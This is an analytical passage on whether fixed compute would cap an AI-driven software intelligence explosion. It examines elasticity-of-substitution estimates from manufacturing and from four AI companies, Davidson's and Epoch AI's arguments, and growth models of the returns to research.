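At today's levels, 1% more compute speeds up progress by a%. If a laboratory divides its research budget well, a also equals compute's share of the money spent on the two inputs, because otherwise the laboratory could speed up its research by moving money from one input to the other. A laboratory that spends 70% of its research budget on compute is therefore closer to its ceiling than one that spends half.

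### An elasticity borrowed from factories

To apply the formula to AI, sceptics need a value for σ. The best-known attempt to supply one is in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay mostly about where AI will be economically useful. Epoch AI wrote that it knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it used American manufacturing as an example. Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, put the elasticity between labour and capital (buildings and machinery) in that sector at about 0.7. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, have since tried to estimate σ for AI research from data on four AI companies.

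A σ of exactly 0.7 makes ρ about −0.43 and puts the ceiling at about five times today's pace. Epoch AI used this σ to estimate that a software-only acceleration would end before a tenfold improvement in efficiency, but did not show the calculation. In the Forethought note, Davidson guessed that the argument was based on the low ceiling. But a laboratory running at five times today's pace would still reach a tenfold improvement, and sooner than it would now. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore needs an additional assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

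Oberfield and Raval compared American factories in high-wage areas with similar factories in low-wage areas, using a census of more than 180,000 plants. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for a single plant, based on how the balance between spending on machinery and labour changed with the local wage. They also included substitution between factories. When wages rise, factories that rely on machines gain customers from those that rely on workers, so manufacturing as a whole shifts towards machines even if no factory changes its methods. This shift accounts for about a third of the total substitution.

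In the final version of their paper, Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate that the elasticity for the whole sector is between 0.5 and 0.7, which gives ceilings between 2 and 5 when a = 0.5. The published figures are somewhat less favourable to an explosion than the one Epoch AI used.

Epoch AI gave two other pieces of evidence. First, of the software fields it had studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI granted that this evidence cannot show whether labour could replace them. Second, software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have already automated a good deal of scientific work without any explosion in research. This bears on how the tasks within research depend on one another, and only indirectly on researchers and experiments.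 Epoch AI called all of its evidence low in quality and did not rule out a σ of 1 or more, but it still thought a software-only explosion unlikely by default.

The argument's numerical support therefore comes mostly from an analogy between training runs and factory machinery. Davidson gives seven reasons to distrust the analogy, roughly from least to most important. Two of them cast doubt on whether the supply of experiments is fixed, since better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs and some improvements need no large experiments. The other five concern the elasticity.

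### Uncertain estimates and slow adjustment

Davidson's mildest objection is that economists find σ hard to measure. If factories buy more machines when wages rise, they may be reacting to the wages, or someone may have invented a better machine. Oberfield and Raval cite a 1978 proof by Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez that data on output, inputs and their marginal products over time cannot by themselves distinguish these explanations. The estimates they list from other studies range from about 0.5, which implies a tight bottleneck, to 1.6, which implies none.

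A sceptic can answer that more careful measurement tends to make the bottleneck look tighter. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They attributed this high figure to the selective publication of results, comparisons between countries, and equations that leave out how firms choose their capital. Correcting for these problems lowered the average to 0.3. At a = 0.5, that change in σ lowers the ceiling from 512 to about 1.35.

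This answers the complaint about measurement well, but it makes the analogy harder to defend. A ceiling of 1.35 would mean that unlimited research talent could speed up AI progress by only 35%. Few sceptics would defend that. If they reject it because AI research is different from manufacturing, they have less reason to rely on 0.7.

Davidson's next objection is that substitution gets easier with time. A factory that suddenly has twice as many workers can do little with the extra ones this year, but in ten years it can have new production lines that use them well. *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (Jones, 2003) models this idea by treating each production technique as a recipe that needs labour and capital in nearly fixed proportions, so σ is low for anyone who keeps the same recipe. When the proportions available to the economy change, people look for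 new recipes that suit them, and the long-run σ depends on how easily they find them.

Jones showed that the long-run σ is exactly 1 if the quality of new recipes follows a Pareto distribution. Most recipes are then mediocre and a few are extremely good, and a recipe that beats a high standard has the same chance of beating twice that standard, however high the standard is. If this applies to AI, a sudden supply of AI researchers would face a bottleneck only until they had reorganised research to make use of their greater numbers. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might do this in days or weeks.

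The sceptic has two replies. First, the factory estimates already allow for a lot of adjustment. Local wage differences last for a long time (the correlation between local wages in 1990 and 2000 was 0.93), so the factories in Oberfield and Raval's data had years to adapt to them. Their comparison does miss inventions that spread across the whole country, but Oberfield and Raval show that including those inventions would put the long-run elasticity between their estimate and 1, so the two inputs would remain complements. Second, Jones's result of exactly 1 depends on the Pareto assumption. In a later version of the paper, Jones defends the assumption by noting that models in which people search for ideas need it to produce steady economic growth. That supports the assumption for whole economies but gives little reason to apply it to methods of AI research.

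The other reply is that the adjustment may be slow, because reorganising research means finding out which new methods work, and that may take experiments too. For example, AI systems can quickly think of many ways to predict the results of large training runs from small ones, but checking those predictions requires some large runs.

Neither reply rules out the values that Davidson prefers. An elasticity between 0.7 and 1 could be 0.75, which gives a ceiling of 8, or 0.95, which gives a ceiling of over 500,000. The long-run argument is a reason to expect a higher σ than the factory figure, but it doesn't determine how much higher.

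Davidson also mentions an extreme case in which labour replaces compute completely. Infinitely many AI researchers could do all the arithmetic of a training run in their heads, so a strict ceiling cannot hold in the limit. He accepts that this is not feasible in practice. AI researchers run on chips, and a language model performs billions of calculations to write a single word, so doing this arithmetic in their heads would use vastly more compute than running the training directly.

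### Extrapolating far beyond the data

Studies of σ usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital. In a software intelligence explosion, research labour would grow by a factor of thousands or millions while compute stayed fixed. Davidson calls extrapolating from such small changes to such large ones "truly heroic", and adds that economists chose the CES function largely because it is mathematically convenient.

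He is right about this, but the same objection applies to the optimistic forecasts. Eth and Davidson's report on the software intelligence explosion assumed ρ = 0. With a = 0.5, this means 100,000 times the labour would make progress 316 times as fast, and nobody has observed a speedup like that. The true σ could also fall as labour becomes more abundant, since researchers would presumably make the easiest substitutions first. Progress would then level off sooner than the CES function predicts. Without the formula, the sceptic can no longer justify a particular number, but there is still reason to expect some limit because a fixed stock of chips produces a limited amount of evidence.

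Past spending offers a partial check on ρ, because a negative ρ limits the gains from extra compute as well as those from extra researchers. At a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, extra compute could speed up research by at most 5.7 times if the amount of research labour stayed fixed. Laboratories' compute has grown much faster than their staff for years. If K meant raw compute and ρ were as low as −0.4, laboratories should by now have more chips than their researchers could use well, and should be spending a falling share of their money on them. Instead, they are still buying chips at a very high rate.

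A sceptic can avoid this problem by defining K as the number of near-frontier experiments, since laboratories need ever more compute to keep that number constant. But the sceptic's argument then assumes that informative experiments must be large, which has mixed support at best. If K is raw compute, a low ρ is hard to believe, whether or not one accepts the factory estimates.

### Smarter and faster researchers

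Economists' estimates cover what happens when a firm has more workers relative to its capital, but not what happens when the workers become cleverer and think faster, as AI researchers might. Davidson expects the bottleneck to limit these improvements less than it limits the gains from adding researchers. He cites a survey by the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked eight AI researchers to compare a company whose researchers are all as good as its median employee with one whose researchers are all as good as its best. The median guess was that the second company would make progress six times as fast.

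This guess is hard to reconcile with the manufacturing figure. At a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, even an unlimited supply of researchers would speed up progress by less than six times, yet survey respondents expected about a sixfold speedup from a staff of excellent humans.

The survey is only eight guesses, however, and the sceptic has a better answer than questioning its size. The formula can already take account of ability. If one brilliant researcher does the work of ten ordinary ones, she counts as ten units of L, and the ceiling stays where it was. Ability raises the ceiling only if it makes each experiment more informative. Suppose that better design lets one experiment teach as much as q ordinary experiments. K is then effectively q instead of 1, and the ceiling becomes

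ceiling = q × a^(1/ρ)

With q = 3, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 rises from 5.7 to 17, but it disappears only if q can increase without limit. A sceptic would say that it cannot, since even a perfectly designed experiment on a given number of chips yields limited information.

Faster thinking has a similar limit. If a project alternates between a week of planning and a week of waiting for experiments to run, instant planning would halve its duration. After that, only shorter or fewer runs could make it faster.

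Even so, the objection seriously weakens the analogy with factories. A more intelligent machine operator does not make a stamping press several times as productive, so factory data contain almost no information about q, which may be the most important number in research.

### How low the ceiling could be

Davidson then works backwards, starting from what ceiling would be believable and deriving ρ from it. He has been told that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which at a = 0.5 means ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he rejects values of ρ below −0.3 and doubts values below −0.2, which excludes nearly all the estimates.

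Davidson's reasons come from conversations with AI researchers and from listing what a laboratory could do with unlimited cognitive labour. It could run smaller experiments, optimise every part of its software, come up with far better ideas, design better tests and stop unpromising runs early. If each of these five doubled the pace and the gains multiplied in full, progress would be 32 times as fast. He points out that a washing-machine factory has much less to gain from optimising each step and has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment.

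The most obvious reply for a sceptic is that the ceiling is low, a possibility Davidson suggests exploring. The five gains probably overlap. Stopping a test early saves less if the test is already well designed, and making the software efficient saves less if the experiment is already small. If the gains overlapped as much as the language-model improvements that Gundlach's team tested together, the combined gain would fall from 32 to about 12. That is still above the level Davidson calls implausible, but a sceptic who also doubts that every item is worth a doubling can easily arrive at 5.

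The ρ that Davidson infers from the ceiling also depends on a. A ceiling of 10 corresponds to ρ = −0.3 only when a is 0.5. If a is 0.3, the same ceiling corresponds to ρ = −0.52, or a σ of 0.66, which is inside Oberfield and Raval's range for manufacturing. Somebody could therefore agree with Davidson about the ceiling and still use a manufacturing estimate of σ, provided that compute is the less important input today. For a laboratory that spends most of its research budget on compute, a is probably above 0.5, which favours Davidson even more strongly. At a = 0.7, a ceiling of 10 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.15.

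This is the most persuasive of the five objections because it concerns AI research directly. It also depends the most on judgement. Someone with a well-founded opinion about the ceiling gains little by converting it into a value of ρ.

### Davidson's estimate

Davidson concludes that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would put the ceiling at about 32 times today's pace or higher. He now thinks the value of ρ = 0 in his earlier report with Eth was probably a little too high. He also finds it plausible that there is no hard bottleneck.

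He says the choice of ρ within his range makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That doesn't quite match the formula. The difference is small up to a tenfold increase in labour, but with a thousand times the labour, progress is 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 and only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. With 100,000 times the labour, it is 316 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 20 times as fast at ρ = −0.2.

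Taking bottlenecks into account, he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defines an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. If algorithms now become three times as efficient every year, a 100,000-fold gain in one year requires an average pace about 10.5 times today's. A ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace would rule that out, but would still allow a gain of about 500-fold in a year if ideas did not get harder to find. At ρ = −0.2, the required pace is possible, but it takes an average of about a thousand times today's research labour, and more as ideas get harder to find.

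Epoch AI called such an explosion unlikely, and most of Davidson's range is compatible with that. Davidson says he isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree about the outcome.

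## Attempts to measure the trade-off between researchers and compute

The sceptics' σ of 0.7 comes from data on factories, and Davidson's range is a judgement about what a laboratory could achieve. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research, using data on staff, pay and compute at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They got two estimates, one implying no bottleneck and the other an almost absolute one.

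### How purchases can reveal the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from prices because a direct measurement would need laboratories that do the same research with different mixes of people and chips, and none were available. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company minimizing its research costs should respond by using more compute per employee, and σ can be inferred from the size of that response.

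Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. The company would then use about five times as much compute per employee if σ is 0.7, ten times as much if σ is 1, and a hundred times as much if σ is 2.

If companies minimise costs, the CES formula leads to a simple equation:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and ln is the natural logarithm. σ is the slope of the line on a graph with these two logarithms as its axes. Whitfill and Wu fitted the line to 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They let the constant differ between companies, so they compared each company only with itself in other years. They also assumed AI systems did none of the research before 2025.

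### Where the numbers came from

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. No company publishes everything the equation needs, so Whitfill and Wu pieced much of it together.

They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business-data firm, whose figures do not separate researchers from sales or operations staff. They took wages from financial statements, which were available from DeepMind for most of the period and from OpenAI for 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps with job postings, salary websites and news reports. They based the price of compute on the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using at the time, converted into a price per calculation.

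Research compute was the hardest to estimate. They added up Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute behind each company's notable models for each year. If a company released no major model in a year, they repeated the previous year's figure. They then took a third of the total as research compute for every company in every year, because the news site *The Information* had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024.

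### One change of definition, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu used these data to estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, researchers and compute are strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of compute does not cap the speed of progress.

They then replaced total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a company could run. In this version, the input is K/T, where T is the compute that the company uses for training in that year. The equation gains a term:

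ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, research needs people and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

The same purchases can support both answers. In an example with invented numbers, a company keeps the same staff at the same wages for some years while compute becomes ten times cheaper. Its training runs and its research compute both grow a hundredfold.

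- Measured in raw compute, the company has responded to a tenfold fall in price by using a hundred times as much per employee. That is a σ of 2.
- Measured in frontier-sized experiments, the price has gone up. Each experiment uses a hundred times as much compute at a tenth of the old price, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs the same number per employee. It has not cut back at all on something that became ten times dearer, which is a σ of 0.

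The companies may therefore have bought more compute either because it had become a cheap alternative to researchers or because every useful experiment had become bigger and needed more of it. The data are consistent with both explanations, so anyone using them to judge the third premise of the bottleneck argument must already have a view on the second, that informative experiments must be large.

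Whitfill and Wu give one statistical reason to prefer the frontier version. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the equation should have left σ roughly unchanged, but σ collapsed. This is a good reason to doubt the raw-compute version, but both versions could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu also think the data behind the raw-compute version is somewhat better.

Another definition would count effective compute, on the view that better algorithms let the same chips run more of the experiments that matter. If algorithms had become ten times as efficient in the example, effective compute would have become a hundred times cheaper, and the company would have used a thousand times as much of it per employee. That gives a σ of 1.5, which means researchers and compute are still substitutes, but less strongly.

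### How firm the estimates are

Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with parts of the data left out or measured differently. The table gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
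| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Pay predicted from local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row addresses a possible confusion of cause and effect. If researchers get better at using chips, their pay and compute use may rise together, which would look like a response to prices. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the pay differences they could predict from local wages for skilled workers, which should not depend on how AI research works.

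They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, which is fair for the frontier version but too generous for the raw-compute version. When compute prices are calculated differently, σ drops to 0.89, which is slightly on the side of complements and not statistically different from 1. (At a = 0.5, this estimate would cap speed at about 325 times today's pace, which in practice differs little from having no ceiling.) For 2020 onwards, the years most like the present, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out even the manufacturing figure of 0.7.

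A more basic problem with the frontier version is that K/T never changes, because research compute is always a third of training compute in these data. Whitfill and Wu have in effect assumed that every company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year, and they warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so relative prices can explain only headcount. An estimate near zero then shows little more than that headcount did not follow relative prices after controlling for training compute.

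In the invented example, σ was 0 because the company ran as many frontier experiments per employee as before. If that number had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, σ would have been 0.7, and if it had fallen to a tenth, σ would have been 1. Davidson argues that near-frontier experiments have become rarer across the world. If they also became rarer inside these four companies, the frontier estimate is probably too low. But development took a growing share of compute for the Olmo models, which points the other way, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

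The third is almost certainly too small, because the list of notable models counts only the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much R&D compute for other purposes as for those runs. This omission would distort the estimate of σ only if the ratio changed over time, since a fixed ratio would affect only the constant.

The 27 observations also contain very little independent information. Chips got cheaper, training runs got bigger and companies grew in the same years, so anything else that changed steadily over the period could look like a response to prices. The method assumes that companies could buy as much compute and hire as many people as they wanted at the going rate, although Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. It also treats employees as interchangeable, so a company paying more for better researchers appears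 to be paying more for the same labour. Whitfill and Wu also report larger errors from simulations, which make the frontier estimate barely compatible with 0.7.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive". They point to the quality of the data and say it is unclear whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow. A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cited Whitfill and Wu only for the possibility that experiment compute is a strong complement to research labour, and left a full account of compute's roles to future work. The study can't support much more than that possibility. It doesn't give either side a reliable estimate, though it does show that the answer depends heavily on the size of useful experiments.

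### What OpenAI's budget adds

The weight a is easier to estimate than σ because at a well-run laboratory it equals compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, calculated it for OpenAI. In 2024 the company spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59%. When they counted only research staff, included those employees' stock compensation and used a broader definition of R&D, the figure rose to about 75%.

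Both figures are above the 50% used in the earlier examples, so they lower the ceiling. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling falls from 5.7 times today's pace to 3.7 times with the first figure and 2.1 times with the second. Even at ρ = −0.1, which is well inside Davidson's range, it falls from 1,024 times to roughly 195 or 18. Davidson would presumably answer that a ceiling of 2.1 is absurd and that ρ must therefore be closer to zero. But the budget shows that an optimist cannot simply assume compute is the less important input.

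### What researchers expect

Researchers should have some sense of what they could achieve with more help. The survey behind the guess of a sixfold speedup is evidence of this kind, but it covers only the quality of colleagues, and a laboratory full of AI systems would also have far more colleagues.

The Forethought report *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes a more extreme case. Its interviewers asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times the cognitive labour. The main conclusions from their answers were that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, because progress would have to wait for experiments to run, and that AI labour could probably extract significantly more insight from the research.

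Sceptics can cite the first conclusion and optimists the second, but neither conclusion determines the value of σ. With a = 0.5, 900 times the labour makes progress 30 times as fast if ρ is 0, about 10 times if ρ is −0.2 and about 5 times if ρ is −0.4. A researcher could describe any of these results as bottlenecked, since all are far below 900.

Epoch AI's earlier interviews are more useful on where researchers' time goes. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, spoke to eight researchers in companies, non-profits and universities. They said that coming up with hypotheses is crucial but quick, and that coding and debugging take up most of their time, even for senior people. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single technique, sparse attention. This suggests that in 2024 more labour would still have sped up many projects.

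The speedup might not continue once AI systems did all the coding. The full version of the interviews, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), concludes that it is unclear how automating tasks would translate into faster projects, partly because of compute bottlenecks. It also mentions that AI agents may need a lot of compute themselves, particularly if they run experiments. One participant described frontier work as looking for training methods that "haven't ever worked on small models, but now work", which also supports the sceptics' view of experiment size.

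These groups are all small, and they answered hypothetical questions about conditions that nobody has worked under. Their agreement that experiments would hold back a much larger workforce deserves some weight because they design and wait for those experiments, but their guesses about the size of the effect deserve less.

### What compute-poor laboratories show

DeepSeek has little influence on Whitfill and Wu's results, though it is an obvious case to study. It contributes only its last two years of data, and because they compare each company only with itself, they don't use the more interesting difference between DeepSeek and a richer laboratory in the same year.

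Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* asks how DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, within months and with less training compute. Training compute covers only the production of the final model, whereas σ concerns the experiments that come before it. A laboratory can run many experiments to find a recipe that needs little training compute, so DeepSeek's lower training compute does not show that skill replaced compute.

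DeepSeek also had the advantage of going second. OpenAI's release of o1 had shown that a model could be trained to reason in this way, so DeepSeek could concentrate its experiments on a goal it knew was reachable. Catching up with o1 is therefore weak evidence of what DeepSeek could have discovered first.

Ho and Whitfill suggest that it would be more informative to check whether software progress comes mostly from laboratories rich in compute or from the same researchers over and over. Talent would look like the scarcer input if the same people kept making breakthroughs after moving to laboratories with fewer chips, and compute would if their breakthroughs stopped. Even this comparison wouldn't fully separate the two, because researchers who move take with them what they learned from experiments on their former employer's chips.

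### Experiments that could settle it

Laboratories give the most compute to the researchers and projects they expect the most from, so comparing teams with more and less compute cannot separate the effect of compute from the quality of the researchers and projects. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much software innovation they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomise both the compute and the research labour each team receives.

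Varying both labour and compute matters because almost any theory predicts that a team will do worse with less compute. The disagreement is over how much extra labour can make up for the loss. Suppose one team gets the normal amount of labour and compute, and another gets ten times the labour but a quarter of the compute. With a = 0.5, the second team would progress about 1.6 times as fast as the first if σ is 1, about 0.8 times as fast if σ is 0.7, and only a quarter as fast if σ is near 0. A sceptic would struggle to explain a clear win for the second team, and an optimist would have as much trouble explaining a result close to a quarter.

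To measure progress fairly, the trial would have to test each team's best method in a much larger model, because a team with few chips may report a method that works only in small ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that a test at the frontier needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. They also propose experiments on scaling alone, to find out how reliably methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If the methods usually carry over, that would support the raw-compute version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate, whereas frequent failures would support the frontier version.

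Teams in the same company talk to each other, so in a trial that gave them different amounts of compute, those with little could borrow results from those with a lot. A trial lasting a few months would also be too short to capture how researchers gradually develop new ways of working with few experiments. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the whole dispute, but they expect to learn more from them than from further analysis of existing data.

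Cunningham and colleagues consider a trial with human researchers expensive and suggest cheaper alternatives, such as using AI labour instead. A laboratory could easily give one team ten times as many AI agents as another, which would resemble the situation that forecasters care about. But if the extra agents achieved little, the reason might be poor judgement rather than a shortage of compute.

The easiest alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could show whether σ is close to zero, in which case doubling the researchers alone would achieve nothing, but could hardly distinguish the values in the main dispute. With a = 0.5, doubling the researchers would speed up progress by 41% if σ is 1 and by 38% if it is 0.7, and no manager can guess that accurately. Asking about a tenfold cut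 in compute would help only a little, since the pace would fall to 32% of normal if σ is 1 and to 24% if it is 0.7.

In 2025, Whitfill and Wu wrote that they planned to run randomised trials to measure σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the data they wanted from laboratories. They cited only Whitfill and Wu's study as existing evidence on how well labour and experiment compute replace each other. Nobody seems to have published the results of such a trial yet.

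## When progress on fixed compute speeds up and when it dies out

Whether progress on fixed chips accelerates depends both on σ, which describes how well researchers replace experiments at a given moment, and on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is the argument's fourth premise. Economists combine the two in a growth law.

### A growth law for software

The economist Charles Jones published the law in 1995 as a model of whole economies. Applied to AI software, it is

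dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × R^m

where A is software efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and R is research effort, meaning labour and experiments combined. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = R^m / A^b

The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate unless research effort increases. The exponent m accounts for duplicated work. Twice the effort gives twice the progress if m is 1, but less than twice if m is lower, because people working in parallel repeat some of each other's work.

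The ratio r = m/b is called the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. To keep progress steady, effort must rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time efficiency doubles, which is 4 if r is 0.5, 2 if r is 1 and about 1.4 if r is 2.

In 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists published the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find. By their measure, research effort in the United States grew 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, or roughly thirtyfold, while productivity grew only 1.41% a year. They put r for the whole economy at about 0.32, so each time productivity doubles, the country needs nearly nine times as much research to keep growing at the same rate.

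Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho reanalysed these data in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and got a similar r of about 0.25, but they found only weak statistical evidence that the measured research effort had influenced productivity at all. The premise has better support in the narrower case of Stockfish, a chess program whose developers publish detailed records. The paper's estimate of b for Stockfish is 0.48, with a standard error of 0.07, so improvements clearly got harder to find.

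### Three cases on fixed chips

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Doubling software efficiency, A, lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so labour, L, grows in proportion to A. Whether progress accelerates then depends on the supply of experiments, E, and on how E and L combine.

In the simplest case, the number of experiments never changes and σ is 1, so that

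R = E^(1 − g) × L^g

The exponent g is the weight on labour, or 1 − a in the earlier formula. Since E is constant and L grows with A, research effort grows as A^g and the growth rate changes as A^(gm − b). It rises only if gm is greater than b, which is the same as

g × r > 1

With r = 1.5 and g = 0.6, the product is 0.9 and progress dies out. With g = 0.8, it is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

If labour and experiments are complements instead, a fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, R. Once R is close to the cap, the growth rate falls in proportion to 1/A^b, however many AI researchers there are. Efficiency keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

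The outcome changes if doubling algorithmic efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments. Both inputs then double, and research effort doubles too, because the CES formula has constant returns to scale. Research effort therefore grows in proportion to A for any value of σ, and progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

The table compares these cases for r = 1.5 and m = 1. It shows how long efficiency takes to double ten times, a gain of about a thousandfold, assuming the first doubling takes one month.

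| Research effort | Test value (above 1 accelerates) | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already at its ceiling | 0 | 64 months | 14 years |
| Experiments fixed, g = 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 months | 12.4 months |
| Experiments fixed, g = 0.8 | 1.2 | 13 days | 6.8 months |
| Experiments grow with efficiency | 1.5 | 4 days | 4.4 months |

When the test value is 0.9, progress is dying out, but software still improves a thousandfold in about a year. So a value just below 1 doesn't rule out large gains in the first year. Eth and Davidson give a similar example with r = 0.7 and no bottleneck. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 35% longer than the one before, but if the first takes a month, software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

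The value that r has to exceed depends on g. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same kind of formula for technology in general, with a weight of 0.7 on cognitive labour, because labour accounts for about 70% of American spending on research and development. With that weight, r has to exceed 1.4. AI laboratories spend a much larger share of their money on equipment. If compute makes up between 59% and 75% of OpenAI's research budget, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, g is between 0.41 and 0.25, and the threshold for r is between 2.4 and 4.

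### Acceleration that ends early

When σ is below 1 and experiments are fixed, the weight on labour falls as labour becomes more abundant, so progress can pass the test at first and fail it later. With equal weights at the start (a = 0.5), acceleration ends once labour has grown by a factor of

(r − 1)^(−1/ρ)

At r = 3, that factor is 5.7 when ρ = −0.4 and 32 when ρ = −0.2, the low end of Davidson's preferred range. If r is 2 or less, acceleration never starts.

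This calculation supplies the step missing from Epoch AI's claim that a software-only acceleration would end before a tenfold gain. With the manufacturing figure of σ = 0.7 and equal weights, the claim holds for any r below about 3.7, a range that includes nearly all published estimates. It could hold for higher values too, because the calculation assumes the loop starts from today's mix of labour and experiments. If laboratories first used AI to multiply their research labour tenfold, they would have used up much of the room to substitute labour for experiments before the loop began.

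### Whether cheaper experiments are still useful

When labour and experiments are complements, the main disagreement is whether experiments that have come to need less compute are still useful. If they are, σ no longer determines whether progress accelerates; otherwise, progress slows even with unlimited AI labour.

In an intermediate case, the number of useful experiments grows as A^e, with e between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, the slower-growing input eventually limits research effort, so progress keeps accelerating only if e × r is greater than 1. At r = 1.5, e has to exceed two-thirds, which means the number of useful experiments must rise by at least 59% each time the AI workforce doubles.

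A sceptic who counts only near-frontier experiments sets e at zero, because an experiment no longer counts once it needs little compute. An optimist can answer that a laboratory can keep testing ideas in models of the same capability, rather than more capable ones, while the compute needed to train them falls. Eth and Davidson give the example of a researcher who can train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. They add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute.

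The compute needed for small experiments seems to be falling more slowly than the compute needed for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach's team that pretraining efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If the AI workforce grew at the frontier rate and the supply of experiments at the small-scale rate, e would be about 0.44 and r would have to exceed 2.3. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the size of the workforce depends on how efficiently chips run finished models, while most experiments involve training new ones.

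Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which new algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to use them. Capability would then stop rising on a fixed stock of chips, even if AI researchers kept inventing better algorithms. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because their compute was growing. A laboratory that expected no more chips would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do.

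### Estimates of the returns to research

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. For four of them, they had only an average rate of improvement, which they compared with the growth in the number of authors publishing on the subject. For the fifth, Stockfish, they had 255 measurements of its strength and a daily count of the tests its developers ran.

| Field | Years | Research effort | r | Range |
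|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems (SAT) | 1997–2018 | Authors | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Authors | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Authors | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |

The ranges are 90% intervals, except for Stockfish's, which is a 95% interval. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the estimate for logic problems is clearly above 1. The lowest estimate comes from the field with the best data, which is also the only field where research effort is measured in experiments instead of people.

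Most estimates for AI rely on a shortcut, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works when both have grown steadily for a long time, but it can be misleading. For Stockfish, it gives 55% divided by 23%, or about 2.4, which is almost three times the estimate from the full data.

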